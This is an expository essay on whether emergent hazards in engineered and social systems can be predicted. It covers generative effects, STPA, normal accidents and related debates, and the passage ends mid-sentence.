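A small mathematical example makes it possible to see exactly which information removes a surprise. Adam and Dahleh (2019), in *On the mathematical structure of cascade effects and emergent phenomena*, use the word "veil" for an observation that hides part of a system and leaves the rest visible. Write Φ for the veil, and a ∨ b for the system that results from joining a and b. There is a "generative effect" if

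Φ(a ∨ b) ≠ Φ(a) ∨ Φ(b).

The left side is what people see when they join the systems and observe the result. The right side is what they get by observing each system separately and combining the observations.

The textbook *Seven Sketches in Compositionality* (Fong and Spivak, 2018) gives a simple case. A system is a way of linking three nodes, which could be sites on a power grid or people who might infect one another. If 1 is linked to 2 and 2 to 3, then 1 is linked to 3, so each system sorts the nodes into groups.

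Suppose component a links nodes 1 and 2, component b links nodes 2 and 3, and the analysts want to know only whether 1 and 3 are linked. Neither component links them on its own, so combining the two answers gives "no". But in the joined system, 1 and 3 are linked through 2.

The surprise disappears if the analysts record the full grouping for each component. The grouping for component a is {1,2} {3}, and for b it is {1} {2,3}. Since {1,2} and {2,3} share node 2, combining the groupings gives the correct result, {1,2,3}.

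In a variation of this example, component a links nodes 1, 2 and 4, component b links nodes 3 and 4, and the analysts' model includes only nodes 1 to 3. The analysts again record every grouping they can. In their records, a links nodes 1 and 2, and b appears to link nothing. They conclude that node 3 is isolated, although it is linked to node 1 through node 4.

| What the analysts record | Component a | Component b | Records combined | Joined system |
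|---|---|---|---|---|
| *a links 1 and 2; b links 2 and 3* | | | | |
| Whether 1 and 3 are linked | No | No | No | Yes |
| Groups among nodes 1–3 | {1,2} {3} | {1} {2,3} | {1,2,3} | {1,2,3} |
| *a links 1, 2 and 4; b links 3 and 4* | | | | |
| Groups among nodes 1–3 | {1,2} {3} | {1} {2} {3} | {1,2} {3} | {1,2,3} |
| Groups among nodes 1–4 | {1,2,4} {3} | {1} {2} {3,4} | {1,2,3,4} | {1,2,3,4} |

Adding node 4 to the model removes the surprise again, but a fifth node could bring it back in the same way. A report can therefore be complete only relative to the model it is based on.

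In this example, joining components can only add links, so separate records may omit a link but never include a false one. If the missing link is a hazard, the analysts will believe the system is safer than it is. This simple version does not cover real components that can also break connections, such as circuit breakers.

Fong and Spivak suggest a practical application in which an official has to combine two local authorities' views on whether an infection could pass from one person to another. If each authority sends only its conclusion, the official may get a different answer than if both send their raw data.

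Adam and Dahleh show that a veil can hide a rule as well as a link. In one of their systems, node B becomes infected if node A does, but nothing infects A. In another, A is infected but has no effect on B. If we record only which nodes end up infected, we see no infections in the first system and only A infected in the second, yet when the systems are combined, both A and B become infected. A component test that records only failures has the same weakness, because a part that would fail whenever its neighbour failed can pass every test in isolation.

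Adam and Dahleh conclude that these effects "depend only on what we wish to observe". A veil produces no surprises if it hides nothing, or if it hides everything and so leaves nothing to be surprised by.

A companion paper, *Generativity and Interactional Effects* (Adam and Dahleh, 2019), proposes extracting from each component a mathematical object that encodes its potential to produce new phenomena when it interacts. These objects resemble the dispositions in Taylor's argument, except that analysts would calculate them from the component instead of adding them after an accident. But the calculation has to start from a description of the component, so it can't account for node 4 if the description omits it.

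### The unknown remainder in a safety goal

Engineers face a similar difficulty when they divide a safety goal among components. Black and Koopman (2009), in *System safety as an emergent property in composite systems*, define emergent and composable behaviour mathematically and identify cases in which engineers can at least partly divide an emergent goal. As Rushby describes the method, they look for local goals that together are equivalent to the goal for the whole system, and allow for an unknown remainder X:

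system goal = goal 1 and goal 2 and … and goal n and X.

For a self-driving car, the local goals would cover components such as the brakes and steering, and X would contain whatever else it takes to avoid a collision. The engineers try to make X as small as possible.

Black and Koopman applied their analysis to a semi-autonomous vehicle and monitored the goals of the system and its subsystems while it ran. The subsystem monitors missed some violations of the system goal, so the subsystem goals did not fully cover it. The monitors did detect other violations, which suggests that dividing a system goal into subsystem goals is useful even when the division is incomplete.

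Rushby objects that the method seems to rest on "an impoverished view of how local goals compose when components interact". He does not elaborate, but the three-node example may show what he means. Suppose the system goal is to keep nodes 1 and 3 apart, and the local goal for each component, a and b, is not to link them itself. Both components meet their goals, but the system fails. X would have to rule out any node that a links to 1 and b links to 3. Analysts who have the full groupings can check this directly, so X is no longer unknown.

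If the link runs through node 4, combining the local goals better does not help, because the analysts cannot check a node they have not modelled. A remainder can therefore arise either because the engineers combined the local goals too crudely or because their model left something out, and they cannot tell which from missed violations alone.

### Can emergence be objective?

Hermann Kopetz, a computer scientist in Vienna, helped Rushby with his talk but wanted a definition that did not depend on the observer. *Emergence in Cyber-Physical Systems-of-Systems (CPSoSs)*, by Kopetz, Bondavalli and colleagues, studies combinations of independent computer-controlled systems. It calls a phenomenon of the whole emergent if it is of a new kind compared with anything the parts exhibit in isolation, whether or not anybody expected it. A phenomenon is of a new kind if the concepts needed to explain it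 do not apply to the isolated parts.

One of their examples is deadlock in a program that sells seats. To prevent conflicts, a process must acquire one lock before it handles the money and another before it assigns the seat. Type A processes acquire the money lock first, and type B processes acquire the seat lock first. Either type runs without trouble on its own. If the two run together, an A process may hold the money lock while a B process holds the seat lock, and each then waits forever for the other's lock.

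Deadlock surprised early programmers, but computer scientists had fully explained it by about 1970. It then stopped being emergent by Hempel and Oppenheim's definition, but it is still emergent by Kopetz's because a process that runs alone never deadlocks.

The two definitions are similar in that both depend on a list of the parts' attributes. Kopetz and colleagues fix that list by allowing only attributes that a part has in isolation, and they drop the reference to a theory. Emergence then doesn't depend on what anyone knows, so an emergent hazard need not be hard to foresee. Deadlock, for example, is emergent under their definition, but programmers can prevent it by making every process acquire the locks in the same order. Kopetz and colleagues say that deadlock is unpredictable even in theory, because nobody can predict which of two processes will win if they request a lock at exactly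 the same moment. That makes it uncertain when a deadlock will happen, but programmers can still work out from the program that one is possible.

They also describe real counterparts of node 4, which they call hidden channels. These are flows of information, often through the physical surroundings, that the sender is unaware of and the designers have not modelled. For example, the processor on a smart card emits electromagnetic radiation that an attacker can measure.

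Ryan (2006), in *Emergence is coupled to scope, not level*, objects more directly to the relative view. Two descriptions of a system can differ in resolution (how much detail they contain) or in scope (which components and what stretch of time they cover). Ryan agrees that emergence is a limitation of the observer when the descriptions differ only in resolution. Anyone with the detailed description could derive the coarse one from it, so the coarse one contains nothing new. But a system can also have a property that no smaller part of it has, at any level of detail. Ryan considers this kind of emergence at least partly objective.

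Ryan's clearest example is a method of splitting a secret into shares. Suppose the secret is 7, and numbers run from 0 to 10 and then start again at 0. A dealer picks a random number, say 3, and adds it to the secret once to make the first share and twice to make the second. The first share is 10, and the second is 13, which wraps round to 2. Someone who has only the first share learns nothing about the secret, however closely they examine it, because any secret from 0 to 10 would fit with some choice of random number. Someone with both shares can see that the step from 10 to 2 is 3, so the secret is 10 − 3 = 7.

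The link between nodes 1 and 3 is objective in the same way. It belongs to a and b together, and studying a alone would not reveal it. The full groupings removed the surprise only because somebody combined them. Ryan's claim is compatible with Adam and Dahleh's, since the link is a fact about the joined system and the surprise depends on what people recorded. Likewise, Leveson's view that hazards are real properties of a system is compatible with Rushby's view that their novelty depends on a model.

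Even Ryan's objective properties depend on some human choices. He concedes that a poor choice of components can lead people to attribute a property to too large a part of the system. Axelsson (2022), in *What Systems Engineers Should Know About Emergence*, points out that engineers choose the components and levels of description to suit their task, and that people on the same project often divide the system differently. He considers an explicit observer essential for handling emergence. He also notes that a phenomenon becomes less surprising once somebody has described it, because people who have never seen it can then anticipate it.

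### From a richer model to foresight

The relative view makes it plausible that for every hazard there is some model that would reveal it, but this does not mean anyone could have written that model before the hazard appeared.

The collapse problem shows that a hazard can be deducible from some model even if no one could have anticipated it. After an accident, anyone can add the right disposition to the description of a component and deduce what happened. Fritzman remarks that deductions made after a discovery are "no more impressive than predicting events after they have occurred". Hempel and Oppenheim require more, namely general laws and conditions that would have supported a prediction "if taken account of in time", but they do not require that anyone could have known them in time.

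Hempel and Oppenheim mention a rival definition by the philosopher Paul Henle that comes closer to what safety analysts need to know. For Henle, a phenomenon is emergent if nobody could have predicted it from the theories accepted at the time and the data available before it occurred. The Warsaw delay was probably not emergent in this sense, though it may still have been unanticipated.

Several people who have tried to define emergence doubt that better models will end surprises. Kopetz and colleagues observe that the laws explaining emergent phenomena are often discovered after the phenomena appear, because only a very knowledgeable mind could predict everything that a set of parts might produce. Rushby points out that engineers always verify a simplified version of a system, and that some systems have no accurate description simpler than themselves. He writes that widespread emergent misbehaviour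 "seems inevitable", though he attributes all of it to ignorance.

Ryan goes further for properties that have never existed before. A scientist can predict such a property only by extrapolating from earlier observations, and Ryan argues that more than one extrapolation will always fit. Only an experiment can decide between them, so nobody can add the property to a model with certainty until it has occurred. Certainty is too strict a standard for safety work. An analyst can list a hazard and test for it without being certain that it will occur, just as Mendeleev predicted germanium without being certain that it existed.

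But Mendeleev had help that safety analysts may not have. His table of the elements had an empty place where germanium belonged, so he knew where to look. The three-node model's records are consistent with one another, and nothing in them suggests a fourth node. The analysts would have to learn about that node from somewhere else, and the relative view doesn't include a method for doing so.

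## The case that emergent hazards can be predicted at system level

The analysts who missed node 4 started from the components and combined what they knew about each one. Leveson starts instead with the states that the whole system must never enter, then looks for ways its parts, operators and surroundings could together produce them. She holds that engineers who search this way can usually predict the emergent hazards of the systems they design.

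### When it is enough to study the parts

Leveson argues that engineers can work out some properties of a system by analysing each component separately and combining the results, but that they cannot work out others this way. She does not object to taking systems apart, since engineers build them from components and can always list those components.

An aircraft's weight is the sum of the weights of its components, however they interact. But nobody can predict gridlock by adding up facts about individual cars, because it depends on the number of lanes, the time of day, how many people want to travel, and whether enough drivers have responded to earlier jams by leaving at another hour or taking public transport.

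Safety, like gridlock, depends on context. In a 2026 paper on healthcare, Leveson compares firing a gun in an empty desert with firing it in a crowded shopping mall. The gun is equally reliable in both places but safe only in the desert, so testing the gun alone cannot show that firing it is safe.

She argues that separate analysis of the parts gives the right answer for the whole only under four assumptions:

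- Each component operates independently.
- Each component behaves the same when examined alone as it does in the whole.
- The components are not subject to feedback loops or nonlinear interactions, in which effects are out of proportion to their causes.
- Engineers can examine the interactions two components at a time.

*STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) describes several cases that violate these assumptions. One concerns the lithium-ion batteries of the Boeing 787. The manufacturer had calculated that a battery cell would vent once in 10 million flight hours, but two batteries malfunctioned within two weeks in 2013. A control system was supposed to open valves and draw smoke out through cooling ducts, but the malfunction also shut down the unit that powered this system, so the valves could not move.

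The chance of losing both the battery and the protection against smoke is

P(battery malfunctions) × P(valves stay shut, given that the battery has malfunctioned).

Analysts who assume independence use the ordinary chance of a stuck valve as the second factor. That chance is small, but in this design the correct factor was close to 1.

In another case, at the University of Graz, the rudder pedals of a flight simulator kept breaking, although the same pedals lasted well in the real aircraft. A real aircraft dips its nose slightly as it comes to a stop, and pilots ease off the brakes when they feel this. The simulator's software did not reproduce the dip, so pilots pressed the pedals harder and for longer. Testing the pedals alone would not have revealed the problem, because they were part of a feedback loop and the load on them differed between the simulator and the aircraft. The best remedy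 was to change the software.

Rushby's pattern, in which A works with B and A works with C but the three fail together, violates the assumption about pairs.

Leveson thinks complex systems today seldom satisfy all four assumptions. She concludes only that engineers need tools that cover the interactions as well as the parts, not that the systems' safety is unpredictable.

### Designed and undesigned systems

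In an appendix to *Safety III*, Leveson writes that "it is usually possible to predict the emergent behavior" of engineered systems, because people designed them, know the design and control changes to it. She relies on a distinction between two bodies of theory that people often confuse.

Systems theory began in the 1920s with the biologist Ludwig von Bertalanffy and others, and engineers first used it for the missile and early-warning systems of the 1950s. Complexity theory grew out of systems theory in the 1960s and is associated with the Santa Fe Institute, a research centre. It deals with systems that nobody designed, such as the weather or communities that keep reorganising themselves. Leveson accepts that predicting emergent behaviour in these systems is very hard or impossible.

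Complexity theory and systems theory also differ on how common emergence is. According to Leveson, complexity theorists classify systems as simple, complicated, complex or chaotic, and find emergence only in complex and chaotic systems. In systems theory, any system can have emergent properties. An emergent hazard in Leveson's sense, as in Kopetz's, therefore need not be hard to foresee.

The distinction is clear for an aircraft, which does not rearrange itself in flight. It is less clear for gridlock, her example, because engineers design the roads but not drivers' decisions about when to leave home. She writes that she can explain why Interstate 5 in Seattle jams every weekday at rush hour. But people have watched that road jam for years, so her explanation does not show that engineers could have predicted the first jam from the plans.

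Leveson counts organisations such as airlines and hospitals as designed because somebody has specified their roles and procedures. Hollnagel considers many such systems intractable. Leveson replies that if the designers of a dangerous system cannot understand it, its operators have little chance of reacting correctly in an emergency. This is a good reason not to build such a system, but it does not prove that none has been built.

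She also appeals to the record of accidents. In 40 years she has found that known processes could explain almost all of them. The exceptions she gives are a few that nobody investigated properly and some older ones, such as 19th-century steam boiler explosions, that involved physics nobody yet understood. This is only weak evidence that hazards can be predicted, because investigators, like Leyman at Warsaw, already know which scenario to explain.

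The boiler example also supports her argument because engineers fitted relief valves before they had a science of thermodynamics. They knew that too much pressure could burst a boiler, and a valve that opened at a set pressure protected against many causes of excess pressure, including some they could not have described. For boilers, it was often enough to foresee the hazard without knowing every causal scenario.

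### STPA on the doors of a train

Leveson's method for finding hazards in advance is System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA). It has four steps, and a train's automatic doors are a small enough system to illustrate all of them.

**Losses and hazards.** Analysts first ask the people with a stake in the system which losses they will not accept. For the doors, suppose there is just one, the injury or death of a passenger. The analysts then list the hazards that could lead to it:

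- H1: The doors close on somebody.
- H2: The doors are open while the train is moving, or while it stands away from a platform and there is no emergency.
- H3: Passengers cannot get out in an emergency.

Leveson and Thomas recommend listing no more than about seven to ten hazards, all stated for the whole system. They would exclude "brake failure" because it is a possible cause of a hazard, and analysts who start with causes tend to overlook the less obvious ones. Negating each hazard gives a safety constraint, so H2 becomes the rule that the doors must stay shut while the train is moving.

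Next the analysts draw the system's control structure, a set of control loops in which a controller sends commands and receives feedback about their effects. A controller can be a program, a person or an organisation.

```
   speed, platform signal, emergency alarm
                  |
                  v
           door controller  <--------  doorway sensors
                  |                          ^
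             open / close                    |
                  v                          |
             door motors  ------------->   doors
```

**Unsafe control actions.** The analysts now take each command and consider four ways in which it could be dangerous:

- The controller does not give the command when safety requires it.
- It gives the command in a situation where the command is dangerous.
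- It gives the command too early, too late or in the wrong order.
- It stops the command too soon or continues it for too long.

Whether opening a train's doors is dangerous depends on whether the train is moving, whether it is at a platform, and whether there is an emergency. These three conditions give 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 situations. A table can cover them in five rows, because in some situations it makes no difference whether the train is at a platform.

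| Situation | Controller opens the doors | Controller leaves them shut |
|---|---|---|
| Moving, no emergency | Dangerous (H2) | Safe |
| Moving, emergency | Dangerous (H2) | Dangerous (H3) |
| Stopped, emergency | Safe, unless it opens them too late (H3) | Dangerous (H3) |
| Stopped, no emergency, no platform | Dangerous (H2) | Safe |
| Stopped, no emergency, at a platform | Safe | Safe, though inconvenient |

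In the second row, both choices are dangerous. If there is a fire on a moving train, no program for the door controller can satisfy both constraints. The designers have to change something else, for example by letting passengers walk through to the next carriage. This is an emergent hazard, and the analysts found it on paper before the doors were built.

**Causal scenarios.** Finally, the analysts work out how each unsafe action could happen. The controller might open the doors of a moving train because the speed sensor has failed, its reading arrives late, or the designers never connected the controller to a speed sensor. The analysts also look for cases where the controller gives the right command but the system does not carry it out, as when a motor jams.

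The same reasoning applies to people. In her 2026 paper, Leveson describes a hospital that introduced a new surgical procedure that required a certain drug beforehand. The nurse had never given the drug before similar operations, and nobody told her this one was different. The usual conversation between physician and nurse before surgery did not cover the drug, and the electronic record did not specify who was responsible for giving it. Everyone thought somebody else was doing so.

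An analyst applying STPA to the new procedure would have had to consider what would happen if nobody gave the drug. This takes no unusual imagination, so the case supports Leveson's view that such hazards are predictable. But somebody first has to decide that a change needs analysis, and in this hospital the omission occurred three times before anyone investigated it with her methods.

### What the drawing leaves out

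The last cell of the table is correct only if nobody is standing in the doorway. If the doors have started to close on a passenger, not reopening them is dangerous. The analysts need a fourth variable to express this, which doubles the number of situations to 16.

The analysts may need a fifth variable to record which side the platform is on. Suppose the platform is on the left and the open command works the doors on both sides. The right-hand doors then open onto the track in the situation that the table marks as safe. H2 covers this danger in general terms, but the analysts will not find it in the table without that variable.

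A computer can generate every combination of the listed variables, and analysts can then remove the harmless combinations. The remaining list is complete for those variables but may omit a hazard that depends on an unlisted one. In Hempel and Oppenheim's terms, the results are relative to a list of attributes.

Leveson and Thomas acknowledge much of this. They call the control structure a model, describe the system itself as an abstraction the analyst conceives, and expect analysts to refine both as they go. Even if the unsafe state is a real property of the train, analysts can find it only through a description someone has chosen.

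Analysts must similarly choose where to draw the system's boundary. Leveson and Thomas advise them to include the parts that the designers have some control over and to treat everything else as environment. Much then depends on how the environment is described, as one case they report shows. A car rental company in Washington state had installed anti-theft devices that disabled a car if it moved while its engine was off. When customers took these cars on ferries, the ship's motion triggered the devices, and the cars blocked the ferries until tow trucks removed them.

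An STPA of the device would include the command to disable the car, and the analysts would look for situations in which that command causes harm. To find the ferry case, they would have to think for themselves of a car being carried by something else.

The handbook sometimes goes further, claiming that STPA identifies "unknown unknowns" early and that, by covering software and human operators, it ensures that the analysis includes all potential causal factors in losses. This is plausible if it means that the method covers every broad kind of cause, but analysts could still miss particular causes of each kind.

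Thomas (2025), in *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios*, proposes a more formal way to construct causal scenarios. Its aims include helping beginners who get stuck and letting reviewers check whether a set of scenarios is complete and find any gaps. Reviewers can use such a check to find loops that analysts skipped, but only if those loops are in the drawing.

### Comparisons with older methods

Leveson's claim that prediction usually succeeds rests partly on how STPA performs compared with older techniques. In failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA), engineers list the ways each component can fail and trace the effects on the system. In fault tree analysis, they start from an unwanted event and work backwards through the combinations of failures that could cause it. Neither is well suited to the burning train, where the doors are dangerous even though nothing in their control system has failed.

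Leveson and Thomas write that in every evaluation STPA found all the causal scenarios that the traditional methods found, and many more, often involving software. They add that it took much less time and money. Other researchers' results are more mixed.

*A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques* describes a test in which 21 undergraduate and graduate students applied STPA, fault trees and FMEA to train door, traffic collision avoidance and anti-lock braking systems. STPA covered more software safety requirements than the other two methods. The students found all three about equally easy to understand and use, with no statistically significant difference. But analysts with little or no experience needed more time for STPA, contrary to the handbook's claim about cost. Because the participants were students, the experiment does not establish how the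 methods compare when professionals use them.

Sulaman, Beer and colleagues applied FMEA to a car's forward collision avoidance system and found results similar to those of an earlier STPA of the same system. One system is a small sample, but the comparison suggests that STPA's advantage depends on the system and on how analysts use FMEA.

In 2014 VTT, Finland's technical research centre, reviewed STPA for control systems in nuclear plants, alongside fault trees, FMEA and HAZOP, a method based on deviations from intended behaviour. VTT found that for some systems STPA had revealed faults that the other methods missed. The Electric Power Research Institute, a US research organisation for the electricity industry, sponsored research on how well traditional methods find hazards in digital control systems of this kind. The researchers concluded that no single method could deal with the systems'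 complexity. Sandia National Laboratories responded by developing HAZCADS, a procedure that combines STPA with fault trees.

In a presentation on STPA for subsea equipment, Kim describes its use on the US missile defence system, which engineers had already analysed with standard hazard methods. Two people spent three months on the STPA and found so many flaws that the government delayed deployment by six months to fix them. Kim also reports that when Japan's space agency tried STPA on an unmanned spacecraft, it found everything in the fault tree analysis as well as additional hazards.

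The missile defence result shows that a review can miss many hazards that a later review finds. It is less clear how much STPA contributed, since two fresh analysts with three months might have found some of the flaws by another method, and there was no second team to compare them with.

None of these studies can establish how many hazards remain. Suppose that FMEA finds 30 causal scenarios and that STPA finds 50, including the same 30. Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake from two catches, by multiplying the sizes of the catches and dividing by the number of fish that appear in both. The same formula gives

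30 × 50 ÷ 30 = 50,

which suggests that STPA has found everything. But the formula assumes that all the fish are equally easy to catch. If both teams work from the same description of the system, neither can find a scenario that the description excludes, and the estimate stays at 50 however many such scenarios there are.

A better test uses a scenario that does not come from either team's list. Leveson and Thomas mention cases in which the analysts did not know that a system had already had an accident, and only STPA identified the cause. These cases are the best kind of evidence for Leveson's position because the analysts could not rely on hindsight. They show that a systematic analysis could have revealed some accidents beforehand. To support "usually", researchers would need a large set of accidents chosen without regard to the method, and a count of the ones that STPA missed.

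### Events that nobody foresaw

Leveson remarks that designing for an unforeseen event sounds impossible, and she concedes that in some cases it may be. Her alternative is to design systems so that people can respond to a hazard whose cause they did not expect. In her 2026 paper, Leveson gives three requirements:

- The people in charge can tell that the system has entered a dangerous state.
- They get accurate information about that state in time to act.
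- They have some means of changing it.

Like a relief valve, these measures deal with the hazard without anyone having to predict the scenario. But they can fail for the same reason as the system they protect. At the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in 2011, the tsunami flooded the basement that housed electrical equipment needed to control the reactors. The instruments also lost power, so the trained operators could not see what was happening or do much about it. Leveson says that modern hazard analysis can detect design flaws of this kind. It very likely can, since the location of the equipment was known, but she made this judgment already knowing how the accident had unfolded.

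She also states that resilience will always be limited, whether people, computers or both are in control. She wants decision makers to remember this when they consider whether to build extremely dangerous systems and how much autonomy to give them.

In her account of daily operation, she follows the Danish safety researcher Jens Rasmussen in writing that people under pressure to be efficient drift towards the limits of safe behaviour, and that they can usually locate those limits only by crossing them. These people are learning from experience rather than analysing the design. Her account is compatible with her claim that emergent behaviour is usually predictable if the predictions apply to the system as designed, and people then begin to operate it differently.

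For this reason, Leveson wants operators and regulators to keep checking whether the assumptions behind an analysis still hold. In the hospital, one assumption was that the conversation before surgery covered everything the nurse needed to know. This stopped being true when the surgeons adopted a procedure that required another drug.

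## The case that some hazards cannot be anticipated

Leveson wants people to keep checking an analysis because the system may change after the analysts finish. Other safety scientists go further and argue that some hazards will escape any analysis, however careful and up to date. Their arguments could support three different conclusions:

- Some surprise will come.
- A particular hazard was unanticipatable, meaning that no analyst could have foreseen it with the knowledge and methods available beforehand.
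- No model could have contained the hazard, even a model built with knowledge that nobody had at the time.

An argument that surprises are inevitable may not show that any particular hazard was unforeseeable. Similarly, a proofreader can be confident that a 500-page book still contains misprints after the final check, even if each one could have been spotted.

### Perrow on small failures that combine

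Charles Perrow developed his argument after the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. The argument relies on two properties of systems. A system has interactive complexity if its parts can affect one another in unfamiliar or hidden ways, as in a chemical plant that uses waste heat from one stage to warm another. It is tightly coupled if its processes run fast and in a fixed order, with little slack and few substitutes.

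Perrow's encyclopedia entry *Accidents, Normal* gives examples of systems with only one of these properties. A dam is tightly coupled but simple, so a failure is easy to understand even if nobody can stop it. A university is complex but loosely coupled, and can usually find a substitute for an absent teacher. A nuclear plant has both properties, and Perrow argues as follows:

1. Nothing is perfect, so small failures keep occurring in equipment, designs, procedures and operation.
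2. In an interactively complex system, two or more small failures can combine in ways that designers did not anticipate and operators do not understand in time.
3. If the system is also tightly coupled, the effects spread before anyone can contain them.
4. Such a system will therefore eventually have an accident that nobody anticipated, however hard everyone tries to prevent it.

Perrow calls this a normal accident. He means that it is inevitable, although it may be rare.

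Some arithmetic shows why the argument is plausible. A plant with 1,000 parts has 499,500 possible pairs of failed parts and about 166 million possible groups of three, so nobody can examine them all. If a plant had a billion dangerous combinations, each with an independent one-in-a-billion chance of occurring during the plant's lifetime, the chance that at least one would occur would be about 63 per cent.

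At Three Mile Island, trouble with a water filter interrupted the normal cooling. Valves in the backup system were closed when they should have been open, and a tag hid the light that would have alerted the operators. A relief valve then stuck open and let coolant escape, while its indicator made it appear shut. The operators cut back the emergency cooling water, as they were trained to do, and more than half of the core melted. Perrow writes that the operators could easily have handled any one of the failures on its own.

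But the best evidence against him is in his own article, *Normal Accident at Three Mile Island* (Perrow, 1981). It describes a report by Michelson, an engineer at the Tennessee Valley Authority, a public power company. Michelson had realised that a leak in this type of reactor could raise the pressure in one vessel, the pressurizer, while pressure in the core fell. Operators worried about overfilling the pressurizer might then cut the emergency water and leave the core short of coolant. The report reached the Nuclear Regulatory Commission in November 1977 and Babcock & Wilcox, which had built the reactor, in April 1978.

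Much the same thing had already happened at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio in September 1977. The operators there cut the emergency water too, but the reactor was running at only about 9 per cent of capacity, and they found the faulty relief valve before the core was damaged. Engineers at Babcock & Wilcox spent months trying to get a warning sent to other plants, but the company sent it only after Three Mile Island.

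Somebody had therefore foreseen the scenario, despite Perrow's statement that normal accidents "are unanticipated". He replies that the industry had far more warnings than it could use. The regulator received about 2,000 event reports a year. Even operators who had read the right memo would have needed to remember it in an emergency and recognise that this was the accident it described. This explains well why the warning did not help, but it does not make the accident unforeseeable. Hopkins (2001), in *Was Three Mile Island a 'Normal Accident'?*, goes further, arguing that management failures readily explain the accident.

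Perrow himself applies the term "normal accident" sparingly. In *Getting to Catastrophe* (Perrow, 2012), he recalls predicting in 1984 that a major nuclear disaster would occur within a decade, and notes that two occurred within three decades, at Chernobyl and Fukushima. He classifies neither as a normal accident because he blames both on management failures.

Perrow's argument gives a good reason to expect some surprise from complex, tightly coupled systems. It does not show that any particular accident was impossible to anticipate, or identify a hazard that no model could have contained. Three Mile Island is a poor example of an accident that could not have been anticipated. The sociologist John Downer points out in *Anatomy of a Disaster* (2010) that engineers learn almost nothing new about valves when one sticks. Normal accidents combine familiar failures, and a model that included the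 right combination would reveal them.

### Hollnagel on systems that change too fast to describe

Erik Hollnagel is the leading advocate of Safety-II, an approach that studies how work goes right as well as how it goes wrong. He presented it in a 2014 book that Leveson quotes at length, and again in *From Safety-I to Safety-II* (Hollnagel, Wears and Braithwaite, 2015).

Hollnagel calls a system tractable if people know how it works, can describe it simply, and can finish the description before the system changes. He gives assembly lines and suburban railways as examples. His examples of intractable systems are financial markets and emergency management after a natural disaster. He argues:

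1. Analysts who want to predict what a system will do, or specify how people should work in it, need an adequate description of it.
2. An intractable system changes before anyone can complete such a description.
3. Its outcomes are often emergent. They arise from conditions that coincide briefly and may leave no trace, so a linear chain of causes cannot explain them.
4. Analysts therefore have only a limited ability to predict the behaviour of an intractable system.

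If an organisation changes every month and analysts need six months to describe it, their description will be six changes out of date when they finish.

Leveson's main reply concerns the third step. She argues that emergent outcomes have causes, which investigators can find in the interactions among components, and cites the Warsaw landing as an accident that is easy to explain this way. A cause can be real even if it is hard to find. When Malaysia Airlines Flight 370 disappeared, investigators had several plausible explanations, all involving known processes, but could not choose between them without the wreckage. She also points out that known processes could explain almost every accident she has come across in 40 years.

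Hollnagel partly agrees with her about causes, though their language suggests a wider disagreement. He writes that people can still explain an emergent outcome, but need "a different kind of explanation" from linear causality.

But people can explain an accident afterwards even if nobody could have described the system in time to prevent it. Leveson replies that engineered systems do not change faster than people can describe them, and that even Hollnagel's intractable examples are largely designed. For example, emergency services arrange supplies, communications and training in advance, and stock exchanges have procedures for halting trade during a panic. A trading halt can work whatever caused the panic, so its designers do not need a current description of the whole market. Leveson concedes that plans for some emergencies are missing or inadequate.

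Hollnagel's argument is therefore strongest for organisations that change often and have few such general safeguards, and these organisations should expect surprises. A scenario could even be impossible to anticipate if it depended on a change too recent for any analyst to know about. But someone who recorded the change could have included it in a model, so the argument does not show that no model could have included the hazard.

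### Are social systems unpredictable in principle?

Hollnagel's case would be stronger if organisations were unpredictable in principle, not just hard to keep up with. The philosopher Simon Lohse examines three arguments that they are in *Social Emergence and Unpredictability* (2025) and rejects them all, though he allows that new evidence could rescue two.

The sociologist Niklas Luhmann made the argument closest to Hollnagel's. An organisation's response to a new tax law, for instance, depends on its internal structure, which is the product of many earlier decisions. Luhmann held that outsiders can never know this structure in enough detail to predict the response. Lohse replies that researchers can learn it by interviewing staff and studying documents, which may be tedious but is possible in principle.

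A defender of Luhmann could say that the members' private thoughts also matter and that nobody can observe them. Lohse answers that social scientists base their predictions on roles, rules, incentives and patterns found in similar organisations, not on private thoughts. This lets them predict roughly which developments are likely, but not how an organisation will behave in detail.

Rough predictions are often enough for safety work. In Leveson's hospital case, an analyst could have predicted that a nurse might not give an unfamiliar drug, without knowing which nurse or which day. Rough predictions are less useful if an accident depends on an unusual combination of details.

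The second argument is based on chaos, in which tiny differences in a system's starting state grow rapidly. In November 1989, a spokesman's improvised answer at a press conference led to the sudden opening of the Berlin Wall. Some people take such events as evidence that societies are chaotic. Lohse accepts that people could not predict a chaotic society far ahead, because they could never measure its starting state exactly. But he argues that striking stories do not show that a society is chaotic. To show that, researchers would need a mathematical model that describes the society adequately and is sensitive enough to small differences. The evidence for chaos is disputed even for stock markets, which have much better data than most social systems.

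The third argument applies Broad's idea of emergence to societies. Each kind of organisation might have its own law, which researchers could discover only by observing organisations of that kind. Lohse considers this coherent but unsupported. Broad's view of chemistry was persuasive in the 1920s because chemists knew a great deal about atoms and still could not predict the properties of compounds. Social scientists know much less about individuals, and that ignorance may be the only reason their predictions fail.

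Lohse counts a forecast as successful if it explains a development and predicts it with above-average probability, even if some details are wrong. He admits that critics may find this too generous. A forecast could pass his test and still miss the rare event that matters most for safety. His paper therefore weakens the claim that no model could include certain social hazards, but it does not show that analysts will foresee them.

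### Cilliers and Dekker on incomplete descriptions

The philosopher Paul Cilliers argued that a complex system has no complete description simpler than itself. He and the safety scientist Sidney Dekker applied this idea to accidents, and their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. In a complex system, many parts affect one another, and small differences can have large effects.
2. Any description simpler than the system leaves something out, and nobody can be sure beforehand that the omissions are harmless.
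3. A description that left nothing out would be as complicated as the system, and no easier to understand.
4. Every usable model is therefore incomplete in ways that may matter.

An incomplete model can still be good enough for a particular purpose. For example, a weight limit can protect a bridge even though nobody has described every lorry that will cross it.

Analysts can also sometimes predict a system that has no shorter description by simulating it. Lohse discusses the economist Thomas Schelling's model of housing segregation. Two types of household live on a grid, and each household is content unless more than, say, 70 per cent of its neighbours belong to the other type. The two types end up in separate areas, even though every household would accept being in a minority. Nobody can deduce the final pattern directly from the rules, but a computer can run through the steps much faster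 than people move house. If a real neighbourhood followed these rules, researchers could forecast the result.

Cilliers and Dekker could reply that a real neighbourhood contains much that Schelling's grid leaves out. It does, but the omissions matter only if they change the result that interests the analysts. The second step of the argument is that analysts cannot be certain whether the omissions change it, which is a weaker claim than that the analysts will be wrong.

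The conclusion is also easy to confuse with a stronger one. Compare these two statements:

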